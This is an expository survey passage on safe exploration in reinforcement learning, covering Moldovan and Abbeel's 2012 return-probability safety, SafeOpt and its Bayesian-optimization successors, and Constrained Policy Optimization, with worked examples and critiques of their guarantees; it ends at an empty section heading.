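# Safe exploration and constrained reinforcement learning at ICML, 2012 to 2017

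## 2012: Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The standard model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another (the transition probabilities), and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to explore, and some of the actions it tries may do damage. Safe exploration means keeping the risk of serious harm within a stated bound while the agent tries unfamiliar actions in order to learn.

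Three papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) limit exploration in different ways. Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 paper requires that the agent be able to return to where it started. SafeOpt, from 2015, looks for the best option without testing unsafe ones, and Constrained Policy Optimization, from 2017, applies cost limits to neural networks.

Many exploration algorithms add a bonus to the reward for actions that the agent knows little about. R-MAX, for example, adds the largest reward available in the MDP to every poorly known transition, so that an agent seeking reward will also explore. The proofs that such algorithms learn efficiently assume that the MDP is ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other and so can undo any mistake. (Textbooks often use a stricter definition, in which every fixed policy must lead to a single group of states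 that the agent keeps revisiting, as Baumann, Noorani and colleagues explain in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026).) The proofs do not apply to a helicopter, because it cannot take off again by itself after a crash.

Another tool comes from Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A constrained MDP has one or more cost functions in addition to the reward, each with a limit on its expected total, and the agent maximizes reward among the policies that stay within those limits.

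Earlier work on safe exploration had mostly treated danger as a property of particular states and actions. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, written with industrial plants in mind, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) called a transition fatal if its reward fell below a threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy was guaranteed to avoid fatal transitions from there on. Their method combined a learned estimate of the worst reward to come with a backup policy that returns the system to a known safe region. On a simulated gas turbine, where high output can cause a damaging hum in the combustion chamber, it explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition. In control engineering, Gillula and Tomlin (2011) used reachability analysis to compute safe regions for systems with bounded disturbances.

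### A safe policy and three rejected alternatives

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) treat safety as a property of a whole policy. They represent the agent's knowledge as a belief, a probability distribution over the possible dynamics of its environment. The belief can correlate the dynamics of different states, so the agent can learn something about a state before visiting it, which they consider essential for safety.

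The agent sets out from a home state and follows an exploration policy. At a random time a recall arrives, much as an operator might call back a helicopter that is low on fuel, and the agent switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is safe if there is one return policy for which

average over the belief of Pr(the agent reaches home after the recall) ≥ safety level.

Moldovan and Abbeel let the user choose a safety level, such as .98, rather than require certainty, because nearly every physical system has a tiny chance of breaking after an unlucky sequence of events. In an ergodic MDP every policy satisfies the constraint at every safety level, so the constraint has an effect only where mistakes can be permanent. The recall has the same small chance of arriving at each step. The bound averages over both recall times and possible worlds, so a policy can meet it and still be riskier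 at a particular moment than the safety level suggests.

Moldovan and Abbeel give small counterexamples to three simpler definitions of safety. One definition forbids a list of unsafe states or actions, in the spirit of the safe regions of control engineering. Such a list can't account for risk that depends on how often the agent does something. In their example, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One keeps a return probability of .8, while the other repeats a risky action until the agent falls, with probability 1, into a state that has no exit. Whether the shared state and action are safe therefore depends on the policy.

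The definition requires a single return policy for all the worlds the agent considers possible, because a way back could exist in each world without the agent knowing which one to take. Suppose that the way back from a certain state leads through U in one world and through L in another, and that the two worlds are equally likely. A way back certainly exists, but the agent does not know whether it leads through U or L.

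The last alternative is to average the possible worlds into one MDP and test for safety there. For example, a passage may be either always open or always closed, with even odds. In the averaged MDP, each attempt to pass succeeds independently with probability .5, so an agent that keeps trying eventually gets through and its return looks certain. In reality, a closed passage stays closed however often the agent tries it. Moldovan and Abbeel object on related grounds to the method of Hans and colleagues, which relies on a best estimate of the dynamics and ignores how uncertain that estimate is.

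Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists under this definition is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves the general problem unless P = NP. Their proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, where each clause needs at least one of three conditions to hold. They build an MDP in which the way home passes through the clauses in order, with three states for each clause, one per condition. The agent can move on from a state only if its condition is true, and the belief gives equal weight to every assignment. An agent that is away from home when recalled then has some chance of returning exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses. A polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a safe policy exists could therefore be used to solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

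### Average dynamics with a penalty for uncertainty

To get around this, Moldovan and Abbeel compute a lower bound on the return probability and hold the bound above the safety level. They go back to the averaged MDP and repair its error with a penalty on every step whose dynamics are uncertain. For a given state and action the penalty term is

σ = sum over next states s′ of the average of min(0, P(s′) − p(s′)),

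where P(s′) is the probability of moving to s′ in one possible world and p(s′) is the average of that probability over the belief. The term is zero where all possible worlds agree, and more negative the more they differ.

They prove that the penalized value in the averaged MDP never exceeds the true value, provided that the total reward lies between 0 and 1 in every possible world, as a return probability does. The proof begins with an exact correction, which multiplies each difference P(s′) − p(s′) by the value of s′ in that same world. Those values depend on the policy, which makes the exact correction awkward to use. But they lie between 0 and 1, so putting 1 where the difference is negative and 0 where it is positive can only underestimate the result. (In the eight-page conference version, Moldovan and Abbeel print "max" for "min" in the theorem, which would turn the penalty into a bonus.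 The algorithm in the same version has the correct sign.)

The calculation then has two steps. The first finds the return policy by solving an ordinary MDP with average dynamics, a reward of 1 for reaching home and the penalty everywhere else. The solution gives each state a lower bound on the probability of getting home from there. The second step finds the exploration policy that collects the most reward and bonus while meeting a safety constraint. The sum of the bounds, each weighted by the probability that the agent is in that state when recalled, minus the penalties on the way out, must be at least the safety level. This is a constrained MDP, which linear programming solves efficiently. The bonus appears only in the objective, so the same constraint works with any exploration algorithm that uses bonuses.

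In one of their test cases, the agent can step east, but its way back depends on the height of a square it has not yet seen. Four of the five equally likely heights leave the path open, so the true probability of return is .8. In the averaged MDP, the agent can retry a failed climb with a new .8 chance each time, so its probability of return is 1. For a move that either always works or never does, the penalty per try is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the move works. Here that is 2 × .8 × .2 = .32. The agent in the averaged MDP needs 1/.8 = 1.25 tries on average, so the total penalty is .4 and the lower bound is 1 − .4 = .6, below the true .8.

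The estimated risk of failure is therefore .4, twice the true risk of .2, as Moldovan and Abbeel report. In their experiment, the agent steps east at safety levels of .6 and below, and stays away at 1.0. An exact correction of .16 per try would give the true safety level of .8. Because the method overestimates the risk, the agent explores less than it safely could, but the safety guarantee still holds.

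### Grid worlds and simulated Mars

The test case is one of a set of grid worlds where every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it observes only the heights of the squares around it. Moldovan and Abbeel gave both the safe and the ordinary explorer a version of R-MAX whose bonus grows with the number of unseen squares a move would uncover. The ordinary explorer drops into places it cannot climb out of. The safe explorer delays a risky drop until it has seen enough of the map to identify a way back. Moldovan and Abbeel also generated random worlds, ranging from 1,000 worlds of 10 by 10 squares to 20 worlds of 40 by 40, and found that the safety constraint increased the fraction of squares explored.

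For a more realistic test, Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using height data from an orbiting camera. Radio signals are delayed by 16.6 minutes, in which a rover at top speed could travel about 20 meters, so it has to navigate partly on its own. Each state was a square 20 meters wide. The simulated rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and then have trouble getting out. They ran the simulation for 15,000 steps and measured how much the entropy, or uncertainty, of the rover's height map decreased.

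| Explorer | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety level .98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| Safety level .90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| Safety level .70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

Even the most cautious of these explorers learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained one, which soon got stuck in a crater and had little left to observe for the rest of the run. An exploration bonus rewards the agent for what it can observe from the next square, but a planner that assumes ergodicity ignores the observations the agent loses by going there. Without the penalty, a constraint of .98 on the average dynamics left the rover doing as badly as with no constraint. At a level of 1.0, exploration was impossible.

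The gain from .98 to .70 is harder to interpret. Moldovan and Abbeel give one figure for each level, on one piece of terrain, and don't report variation across repeated runs. Loosening the constraint lets the rover explore more ground but increases the risk from craters. At some level below .70 the added risk must outweigh the added ground, since the unconstrained explorer came last. Entropy is also an indirect measure of safety. It shows that the rover kept moving, but not how often a rover at each level would be lost.

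Computation limits the method. Moldovan and Abbeel describe their algorithm as almost as efficient as planning in a known MDP, but it has to replan after every step. At 5.86 seconds a step, 15,000 steps take about a day, on a map of only 5,000 squares. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), who extend the ideas behind SafeOpt to MDPs in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call the linear program demanding even for small state spaces.

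### What the guarantee covers when the plan changes

In each round, the algorithm updates the belief, makes a plan, and takes a single action. It also resets the home state to the agent's current position, so the safety guarantee applies to each plan separately. If the agent followed a plan until a recall, it could return to where that plan began with at least the required probability. Turchetta and colleagues accordingly describe the guarantee as one that applies at every time step. It does not ensure that the rover can still drive back to its landing site after 15,000 steps.

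Small risks can add up from plan to plan. If each of 100 successive plans carried the full 2 percent risk allowed on its first step, the agent would have only about a 13 percent chance of completing them all without an irreversible loss (0.98 to the power of 100). The Mars results do not suggest losses on that scale, but the theorem does not rule them out. Baumann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a delivery robot that can take a shortcut through a crowd, at a 1 percent risk of destruction on each trip. The shortcut earns an average of about 89 points per trip and the safe detour 80, but a robot that always takes the shortcut will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

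Resetting the home state also means that once a rover has slid into a crater, the crater floor becomes its home, and the rover can satisfy the constraint by staying there.

The guarantee also depends on the agent's belief, because the required probability is an average over the worlds the agent considers possible. The guarantee offers no protection in a world outside that set. In the Mars simulation, the planner is given the exact slopes the rover can manage, and only the terrain heights are uncertain. For a real rover on loose sand, both would be uncertain.

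### Is reversibility the right definition?

A more basic objection is to the definition itself. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei called the focus on ergodicity flawed because it "rules out irreversible good actions as well as bad", citing a 2014 overview by Pecka and Svoboda. For example, a robot built to cut boards to length can never restore them, so requiring reversibility would rule out its intended work. Ray, Achiam and Amodei were arguing for constrained MDPs as the standard formalism for safe exploration, and Achiam was the lead author of the 2017 paper on Constrained Policy Optimization, but the objection doesn't depend on accepting constrained MDPs.

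Their summary of the 2012 definition is stricter than the original. They describe an agent that never enters a state from which it cannot return, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses similar wording, but Moldovan and Abbeel allow a stated probability of not returning. That allowance does little to answer the objection, however. Lowering the safety level admits useful and ruinous irreversible actions equally, because the constraint does not measure how bad it would be to be unable to return.

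The definition can also be too lenient. Returning home means returning to a state in the model, and the model contains only what its designer put in. If a household robot's state records only its position, the robot can break a vase, drive back to its dock and count as safe. If the state also records household objects, the constraint forbids breaking the vase, but it also forbids harmless changes such as using up the milk.

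In an earlier workshop paper of the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel set out three formulations of safety for different uses, and reversibility was one of them. It suited a crawling robot that must not get stuck in earthquake rubble. A chemical plant that experiments with its settings would instead need a minimum expected revenue, and a helicopter could stay within ranges of speed and tilt that experienced pilots had specified. The 2012 framework accepts constraints of all three kinds, singly or together.

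With this definition, the designer of a mobile robot does not have to list hazards such as craters, rubble and ditches, because anything the robot cannot get out of counts against a plan. Ray and colleagues grant that reversibility can be a good rule of thumb in some robotics problems. It is most convincing where getting stuck is the main danger and the task, like mapping, does not change the environment.

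Later work on robots and control has kept the return requirement and usually combined it with others. *When to Ask for Help* uses reversibility to reduce how often a person has to step in while a robot learns without resets. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (e4)* uses a separate escape policy to get back to known states, inside a constrained MDP whose cost limits apply throughout learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) reviews recent control methods, including one that plans ahead so that the agent can always return to a safe state. The agent can return to any state in a safe set, which is a looser requirement than returning to one fixed home state.

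## 2015: SafeOpt looks for the best option without testing unsafe ones

The ability to return to an earlier state matters when an action changes what the agent can do next. In many experiments, actions don't have this effect, and the danger comes from the trial itself. For example, a doctor adjusting electrodes along a patient's injured spinal cord can go back to an earlier setting after any trial, but a bad setting may hurt the patient while it is on.

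Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) address this kind of problem in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. There is a finite set of options, each with an unknown score, and testing an option reveals its score plus random noise. The algorithm has to find the option with the highest score while testing only options whose true score is at or above a safety threshold. The user supplies at least one safe option at the start, because otherwise the first test could be unsafe.

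Sui and colleagues studied only bandit problems, in which each choice earns a reward but leaves the situation unchanged. This excludes problems like the one in the 2012 paper, with its craters and cliffs. They describe Moldovan and Abbeel's problem as more general, but add that it sometimes has no safe policy, requires far more complex algorithms and has no guarantee of convergence. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, fits into 13 lines of pseudocode, and they prove that it finds a nearly optimal option among those it can safely reach.

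### How one safe option certifies its neighbors

Knowing that one option is safe helps in judging the others only if similar options have similar scores. SafeOpt relies on this assumption in two ways.

SafeOpt models the scores with a Gaussian process, a probability model over functions. For every option, tested or not, the model gives a predicted score and a standard deviation that measures the prediction's uncertainty. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the scores of two options are correlated, usually based on the distance between them, so the standard deviation is small near a tested option and grows with distance. SafeOpt turns each prediction into a confidence interval that extends some number of standard deviations above and below the predicted score. It keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals for the same option, so an interval can shrink but never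 widen.

SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the score can change: the scores of two options differ by at most L times the distance between them. The safe set consists of the options that SafeOpt has certified so far. A new option x′ joins it if some option x already in the set satisfies

lower bound at x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ threshold.

Suppose the options lie along a line, the threshold is 0 and L is 1. After some trials at point 0, the lower bound on its score is 0.5. The score can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, so every point from 0 to 0.5 must score at least 0. SafeOpt can now test point 0.5. If the lower bound there is 0.3, the safe set extends to 0.8.

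In each round, SafeOpt identifies two kinds of options within the safe set. A possible maximizer is an option whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set, so it could still be the best. A possible expander is an option that would certify new options as safe if its score equaled its upper bound, so testing it might enlarge the safe set. For example, if the upper bound at point 0.5 is 0.9 before testing, a score of 0.9 would certify points up to 1.4, so point 0.5 is an expander. SafeOpt then tests the maximizer or expander with the widest confidence interval.

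SafeOpt cannot expand across an unsafe region. Suppose that the score in the example falls to 0 at point 1, stays negative until point 2 and then climbs to a high peak at point 3. Since the score changes by at most 1 per unit, a point x to the left of point 1 scores at most 1 − x. It can therefore certify points only up to x + (1 − x) = 1, and SafeOpt never reaches the peak, however many trials it runs. A stretch of barely safe options can also stop the expansion, because noise leaves every score uncertain by some margin ε, and an option that exceeds the threshold by less than ε cannot certify any neighbor.

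Sui and colleagues therefore measure success against the best reachable score. This is the highest score among the options that one could certify as safe by repeating the argument from the starting options, knowing each score to within ε.

### One failure probability for the whole run

The user chooses a failure probability, say 5 percent. By the main theorem, there is then at least a 95 percent chance that every option SafeOpt tests scores at or above the threshold and that, after a finite number of trials, the option with the highest lower bound scores within ε of the best reachable score. The 5 percent covers the entire run, however long it is, whereas the 2012 guarantee covers only one plan at a time.

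The theorem has four conditions. The starting options must be safe. The scores must obey the Lipschitz constant that the user enters. The noise must average zero, whatever happened in earlier trials, and stay within a fixed range. Finally, the user must know an upper bound B on the square of the score function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is a space of functions built from the kernel. This norm measures the function's complexity and is larger for functions that vary more sharply than the kernel suggests. The theorem applies to any fixed score function that meets these conditions, even if it doesn't come from a Gaussian process.

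B enters the formula for the width of the confidence intervals. They extend √β standard deviations in each direction, where

β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t / failure probability).

Here t is the trial number and γ measures how much information t trials can give about the function. At the tenth trial, with a failure probability of 10 percent and γ equal to 1, the second term alone is about 29,300, so the interval extends more than 170 standard deviations each way. With such wide intervals, SafeOpt would hardly ever certify a new option as safe. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that overly conservative bounds slow the algorithm considerably.

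### Random functions, movie ratings and injured rats

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two other algorithms. GP-UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, always tests the option with the highest upper bound and ignores the safety threshold. Safe-UCB applies the same rule within the safe set, so it never tests an option just to enlarge the set.

Sui and colleagues first drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process on a grid of 50 by 50 points, and started from 100 different safe points on each. After 100 trials, SafeOpt had on average come closer to the best reachable score than Safe-UCB, which sometimes skipped low-scoring points at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local peak. Both very rarely tested an unsafe point. GP-UCB found even higher scores because it could cross unsafe regions, but it tested a number of unsafe points. The functions were deliberately chosen to match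 SafeOpt's assumptions exactly, so the experiment checks the theory but doesn't show how common such functions are.

The second experiment used MovieLens-100k, a dataset of 943 people's ratings of 1,682 movies. The threshold was the average rating, and the algorithms could recommend only movies that the person had rated. For one user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate* and *Star Wars*, all above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it.

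The third experiment used measurements from rats with spinal cord injuries. The score was the activity that electrical stimulation produced in the leg muscles, and the data covered 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

The movie and rat experiments replayed recorded data, so SafeOpt was not tested on live viewers or animals. Sui and colleagues also fitted the kernel to the recorded stimulations, which gave the algorithm an estimate of smoothness that a doctor with a new kind of patient might not have. SafeOpt did little better than Safe-UCB. It reached a slightly larger set of movies, and the average muscle response was nearly the same. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for staying inside the safe set than for SafeOpt's way of enlarging it.

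### From quadrotors to patients

SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimization, which uses a probability model of an unknown function to choose what to test next. Engineers use Bayesian optimization to tune controllers, where every trial takes time and a bad one can break the machine. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) reported the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot. The algorithm tuned two settings of the position controller on a small quadrotor that had to move one meter sideways. It chose from 10,000 combinations, including some that were certain to cause a crash. Starting from a stable but poor controller, it found a fast and smooth one in 30 experiments without testing an unsafe combination. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun with an unstable controller.

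Berkenkamp and colleagues left out the Lipschitz constant, which they considered one more parameter to tune. Their version certifies an option as safe when the Gaussian process's lower confidence bound is above the threshold, using intervals of two standard deviations on each side of the mean. Sui and colleagues had already suggested using the confidence intervals alone in practice, and had proved a variant of their theorem for a rule that accepts either this certificate or the one based on the Lipschitz constant.

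The quadrotor test used a single number to measure both performance and safety. This is a problem when a controller can follow its path well while, for example, tilting dangerously. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) therefore let the user define several safety functions separate from performance, and again tuned a quadrotor.

SafeOpt picks the widest interval, but with separate functions, widths are hard to compare if one function measures temperature and another gripping force. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which first enlarges the safe set and then looks for the best option inside it. In a medical trial, the first stage could consist only of asking patients whether a stimulus is comfortable. Sui and colleagues used StageOpt to choose spinal cord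 stimulation for patients with spinal injuries, and report that it explored a larger safe region and found a better stimulation strategy than expert physicians.

StageOpt still cannot reach safe options that are separated from its starting point by unsafe ones. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) can do this for robots, because a trial takes time and the experimenter can interrupt it. GoSafe first learns the states from which a controller with a good safety record can still rescue the robot. It then tries controllers not known to be safe, and switches to the rescue controller when the robot reaches the edge of that set of states. Under suitable assumptions about the dynamics, Baumann and colleagues prove that GoSafe finds the best safe controller overall while avoiding failures with high probability. They tested it on a Furuta pendulum, which a motor has to balance upright on a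 rotating arm. The method requires intervening before harm occurs, so it would not help with a stimulus that is immediately painful.

SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, returns to problems in which actions change the state. The agent knows exactly where each action leads, but not which states are safe. It enters a state only if the SafeOpt argument certifies that state as safe, it can get there from the current safe set, and it can return through certified states. The last condition is the return requirement from 2012. SafeMDP checks it separately from safety, so it does not need the earlier method's large linear program. In exchange, it cannot handle unknown or random transitions. Turchetta and colleagues prove that SafeMDP explores the whole safely reachable region, up to the chosen accuracy, with one failure probability covering the entire run.

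Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a map of Mars with 1-meter squares, much finer than in the 2012 simulation. In 525 iterations the simulated rover explored over 80 percent of the area it could safely reach. Without the return requirement it soon got stuck, and without the safety threshold it crossed the rim of a crater and attempted a slope that was too steep. For the experiment, however, they replaced the theorem's wide intervals with much narrower ones of fixed width. They write that this choice aims at safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run.

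The later uses are mostly in robotics and control. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) lists safe optimization on quadrotors, rotary drives and legged robots. Its most recent examples include two from 2024: a quadcopter whose dynamics change over time and a steering controller for cars. The review also covers methods without safety constraints. Of its 110 hardware studies, 26 used laboratory demonstrators such as quadrotors and pendulums, mainly to show that a new method works in principle.

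### Practical versions drop the conditions of the proof

The quadrotor and Mars experiments both used narrower intervals than the theorem requires. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report the same of every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants that they knew of. Programmers usually set the interval to two, three or four standard deviations, so the safety guarantee no longer applies.

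To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function. They compared intervals of the usual two standard deviations with intervals from a more recent formula, which are valid and narrow enough to use but still require a bound on the norm. They allowed a failure probability of 1 percent for the formula.

| Width of the confidence intervals | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
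|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Formula, with the norm set too low | 1,338 |
| Formula, with the true norm | 0 |

The threshold lay just below the function's average, so unsafe options were probably plentiful, and other functions may lead to fewer unsafe trials. In a related test, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions and 10,000 datasets for each, and counted the datasets for which the function left its interval of two standard deviations. The average was 2,727 out of 10,000, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. The usual setting thus works well for some functions and badly for others, and the user cannot tell in advance which kind they have. The user also cannot safely adjust the width by trial and error, because each error would mean testing an unsafe option.

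The formula works if the user knows the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive a bound on it from the kind of knowledge engineers have. A very high guess doesn't help, because it makes the intervals so wide that the algorithm stops exploring. In a shorter paper, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that as long as safety depends on this bound, nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice.

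Their remedy, LoSBO, relies on the Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise. In the example with threshold 0 and L equal to 1, suppose a trial at point 0 gives 0.6 and the noise is never larger than 0.1. The true score there is at least 0.5, so every point within 0.5 of it is safe. This conclusion is certain if the constant and the noise limit are correct. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe option to test, so errors in that model can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. LoSBO did well in simulations, but there is no proof that it finds a nearly optimal option.

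Bottero, Luis and colleagues, including Berkenkamp, took the opposite approach in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). They avoid using the Lipschitz constant, which they call "a difficult tuning parameter in practice." Their method tests the option that gives the most information about which others are safe. It works on continuous ranges, whereas SafeOpt has to go through a finite list. With 100 values for each setting, as in the quadrotor test, six settings would make a trillion combinations. But their safety proof assumes a bound on the norm, which Fiedler and colleagues consider unknowable in practice.

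A user of these methods therefore has to know either the norm or the Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant is the most the outcome can change when a setting changes by one unit. It seems the better choice where physical knowledge is available, because an engineer may be able to work it out from physics or a detailed simulation. For a patient's response to a new kind of stimulation, it could be as hard to find as the norm. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating it from trials does not solve the problem, because those trials would already have to be safe.

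The criticism has not changed common practice much. Stenger and colleagues, who include two of LoSBO's inventors, write in 2026 that most applications still use a fixed width. They accept that this often invalidates the guarantee but think it can still produce usefully cautious behavior. The successful robot experiments support this view, though their review also mentions a 2019 study in which poorly chosen model settings led to unsafe trials.

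Among newer variants of SafeOpt, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) covers several kinds of noise but still takes the norm as an input. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) replaces the confidence intervals with a different kind of uncertainty bound and states its safety theorem for each iteration. The algorithm in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adjusts the width of the intervals during the run, based on whether the latest trial violated the constraint and how often the user will accept violations. Because it allows some violations, it suits a robot whose crashes only lose time, but not a medical treatment where a single violation harms the patient.

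## 2017: Constrained Policy Optimization applies cost limits to neural networks

SafeOpt picks from a finite list of options, and Moldovan and Abbeel's method plans over every state on a map. Neither can train a neural network to control a walking robot, because the network has thousands of adjustable parameters and the robot's position and speed vary continuously. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) address this case with a constrained MDP, which limits expected cost. They describe their algorithm, CPO, as the first general-purpose algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning "with guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration."

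### Why a limit instead of a penalty

A simpler way to discourage unsafe behavior is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but the designer then has to choose how heavily to weight the penalty. Achiam and colleagues show how sensitive the results can be to this choice in a simulated task called Ant-Circle. A four-legged robot ant earns reward for running along a circle with a radius of 10, and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends more than 3 units to the left or right of the center. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant earned the reward but incurred very high costs, while with a weight of 5 it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

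A weight in between may work, but the designer would have to find it by training the robot repeatedly, and it could be different for another robot. With a cost limit, the designer states how much cost is acceptable (10 in this task), and the algorithm works out the weight.

### Predicting the cost of a new policy

In each round of training, the agent runs its current policy to collect data, then adjusts the network's parameters. To keep every policy within the limit, the algorithm has to predict the cost of a new policy before running it. But its data come from the old policy, and the new one may lead the agent into different states.

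CPO therefore keeps each new policy close to the last one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the new and old policies give to an action. It is zero if the policies agree and grows as they diverge. The trust region is the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is below a limit, which Achiam and colleagues set to 0.01. For a robot with one motor and a fixed amount of randomness in its actions, this limit lets the average action shift by about 0.14 standard deviations per update. CPO takes the trust region from TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a 2015 algorithm without cost limits.

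The theory behind CPO is a bound on how much the expected cost can change between two policies:

change in expected cost ≤ A / (1 − γ) + γ √(2D) ε / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, so a cost t steps in the future has weight γ^t, and D is the average KL divergence. A and ε both depend on the cost advantage of an action, which is how much more total cost the agent should expect if it takes that action once and then follows the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. A is the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visits. ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. Reward has a matching lower bound, with a minus sign before the second term.

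The proof starts from an exact formula, in which the change in cost equals the average advantage over the states the new policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. The agent has no data on those states, so Achiam and colleagues use the states the old policy visits instead. The error is at most ε times the difference between the two distributions of visited states, again divided by 1 − γ. They prove that this difference is small if the two policies choose similar actions on average. Earlier bounds relied on the largest divergence in any single state, whereas TRPO limits the average, so the new bound also helped explain why TRPO worked.

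An algorithm could require the whole upper bound to stay under the cost limit. Every update would then be safe, and reward would never fall. But the second term is so large when γ is close to 1 that the agent could take only tiny steps. CPO leaves this term out of the constraint and relies on the trust region to keep it in check. Each update solves the following problem:

maximize the estimated reward gain, subject to
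current expected cost + A / (1 − γ) ≤ cost limit, and
D ≤ KL limit.

The new policy's cost can then exceed its limit by at most the second term of the bound, with D set to the KL limit.

### How CPO computes an update

Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a large network. CPO replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations based on their gradients, and the KL divergence with a quadratic approximation. With a single cost limit, the simplified problem has a closed-form solution.

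Suppose a policy has two parameters. The reward gradient is (1, 1), so raising either parameter increases reward, and the cost gradient is (1, 0), so only the first parameter affects cost. The cost is already at its limit, and the trust region allows a step of length 0.1. Without the cost limit, the best step is (0.071, 0.071), which raises the cost by 0.071. CPO instead takes the step (0, 0.1), which leaves the cost unchanged but reduces the estimated reward gain from 0.141 to 0.1. A penalty weight of 1 on the cost would produce the same step, and CPO recalculates this weight at every update.

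If the cost is 0.05 over the limit, CPO steps to (−0.05, 0.087), which brings the cost back to the limit and still gains some reward. If the cost is 0.2 over, no step of length 0.1 can bring it back to the limit, so CPO takes a recovery step, (−0.1, 0), which ignores reward and reduces cost as much as the trust region allows.

Because the approximations may be wrong, CPO follows each calculation with a line search, which shortens the step until estimates from the collected data satisfy the constraints. Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin called cost shaping. A second neural network learns to predict the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (20 for the ant), and CPO adds this probability to the cost. The agent therefore incurs costs before it reaches the unsafe area.

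### What the guarantee allows

With the discount factor of 0.995 and KL limit of 0.01 from the experiments, the worst-case overshoot is

0.995 × √0.02 × ε / 0.005² ≈ 5,600 ε.

The cost limits in the Circle tasks are 5 and 10. To guarantee an overshoot of less than 1, ε would have to be below about 0.0002. Before shaping, the cost is at most 1 per step, so its discounted total is at most 1 / 0.005 = 200. Once ε reaches 0.036, the theorem allows an overshoot of 200 and no longer rules out any policy. ε shrinks as the policies become more alike, but the agent cannot measure it because it is a maximum over all states, including ones the agent has never visited. Reducing the factor of 5,600 to 560 would take a KL limit 100 times smaller.

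The theorem also describes the exact update, while the practical algorithm adds errors from its approximations and from limited data, so "near-constraint satisfaction" has to be shown experimentally. The theory explains why small steps should help, but at these settings it doesn't guarantee a useful level of safety.

Even a policy that meets its limit can cause harm, because the limit applies to the expected cost. In one task, the agent has to avoid bombs and the limit is 0.1 bombs per episode, so it may hit one bomb every ten episodes on average. Ignoring discounting, a policy can meet a limit of 10 unsafe steps by taking 10 in every run, or 100 in one run out of ten and none in the rest. SafeOpt, by contrast, aims to keep every trial above its threshold. Ray and colleagues note that a constrained MDP can also limit the probability of a high total cost, or the average cost of the worst outcomes,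 but CPO as published does neither.

### The Circle and Gather experiments

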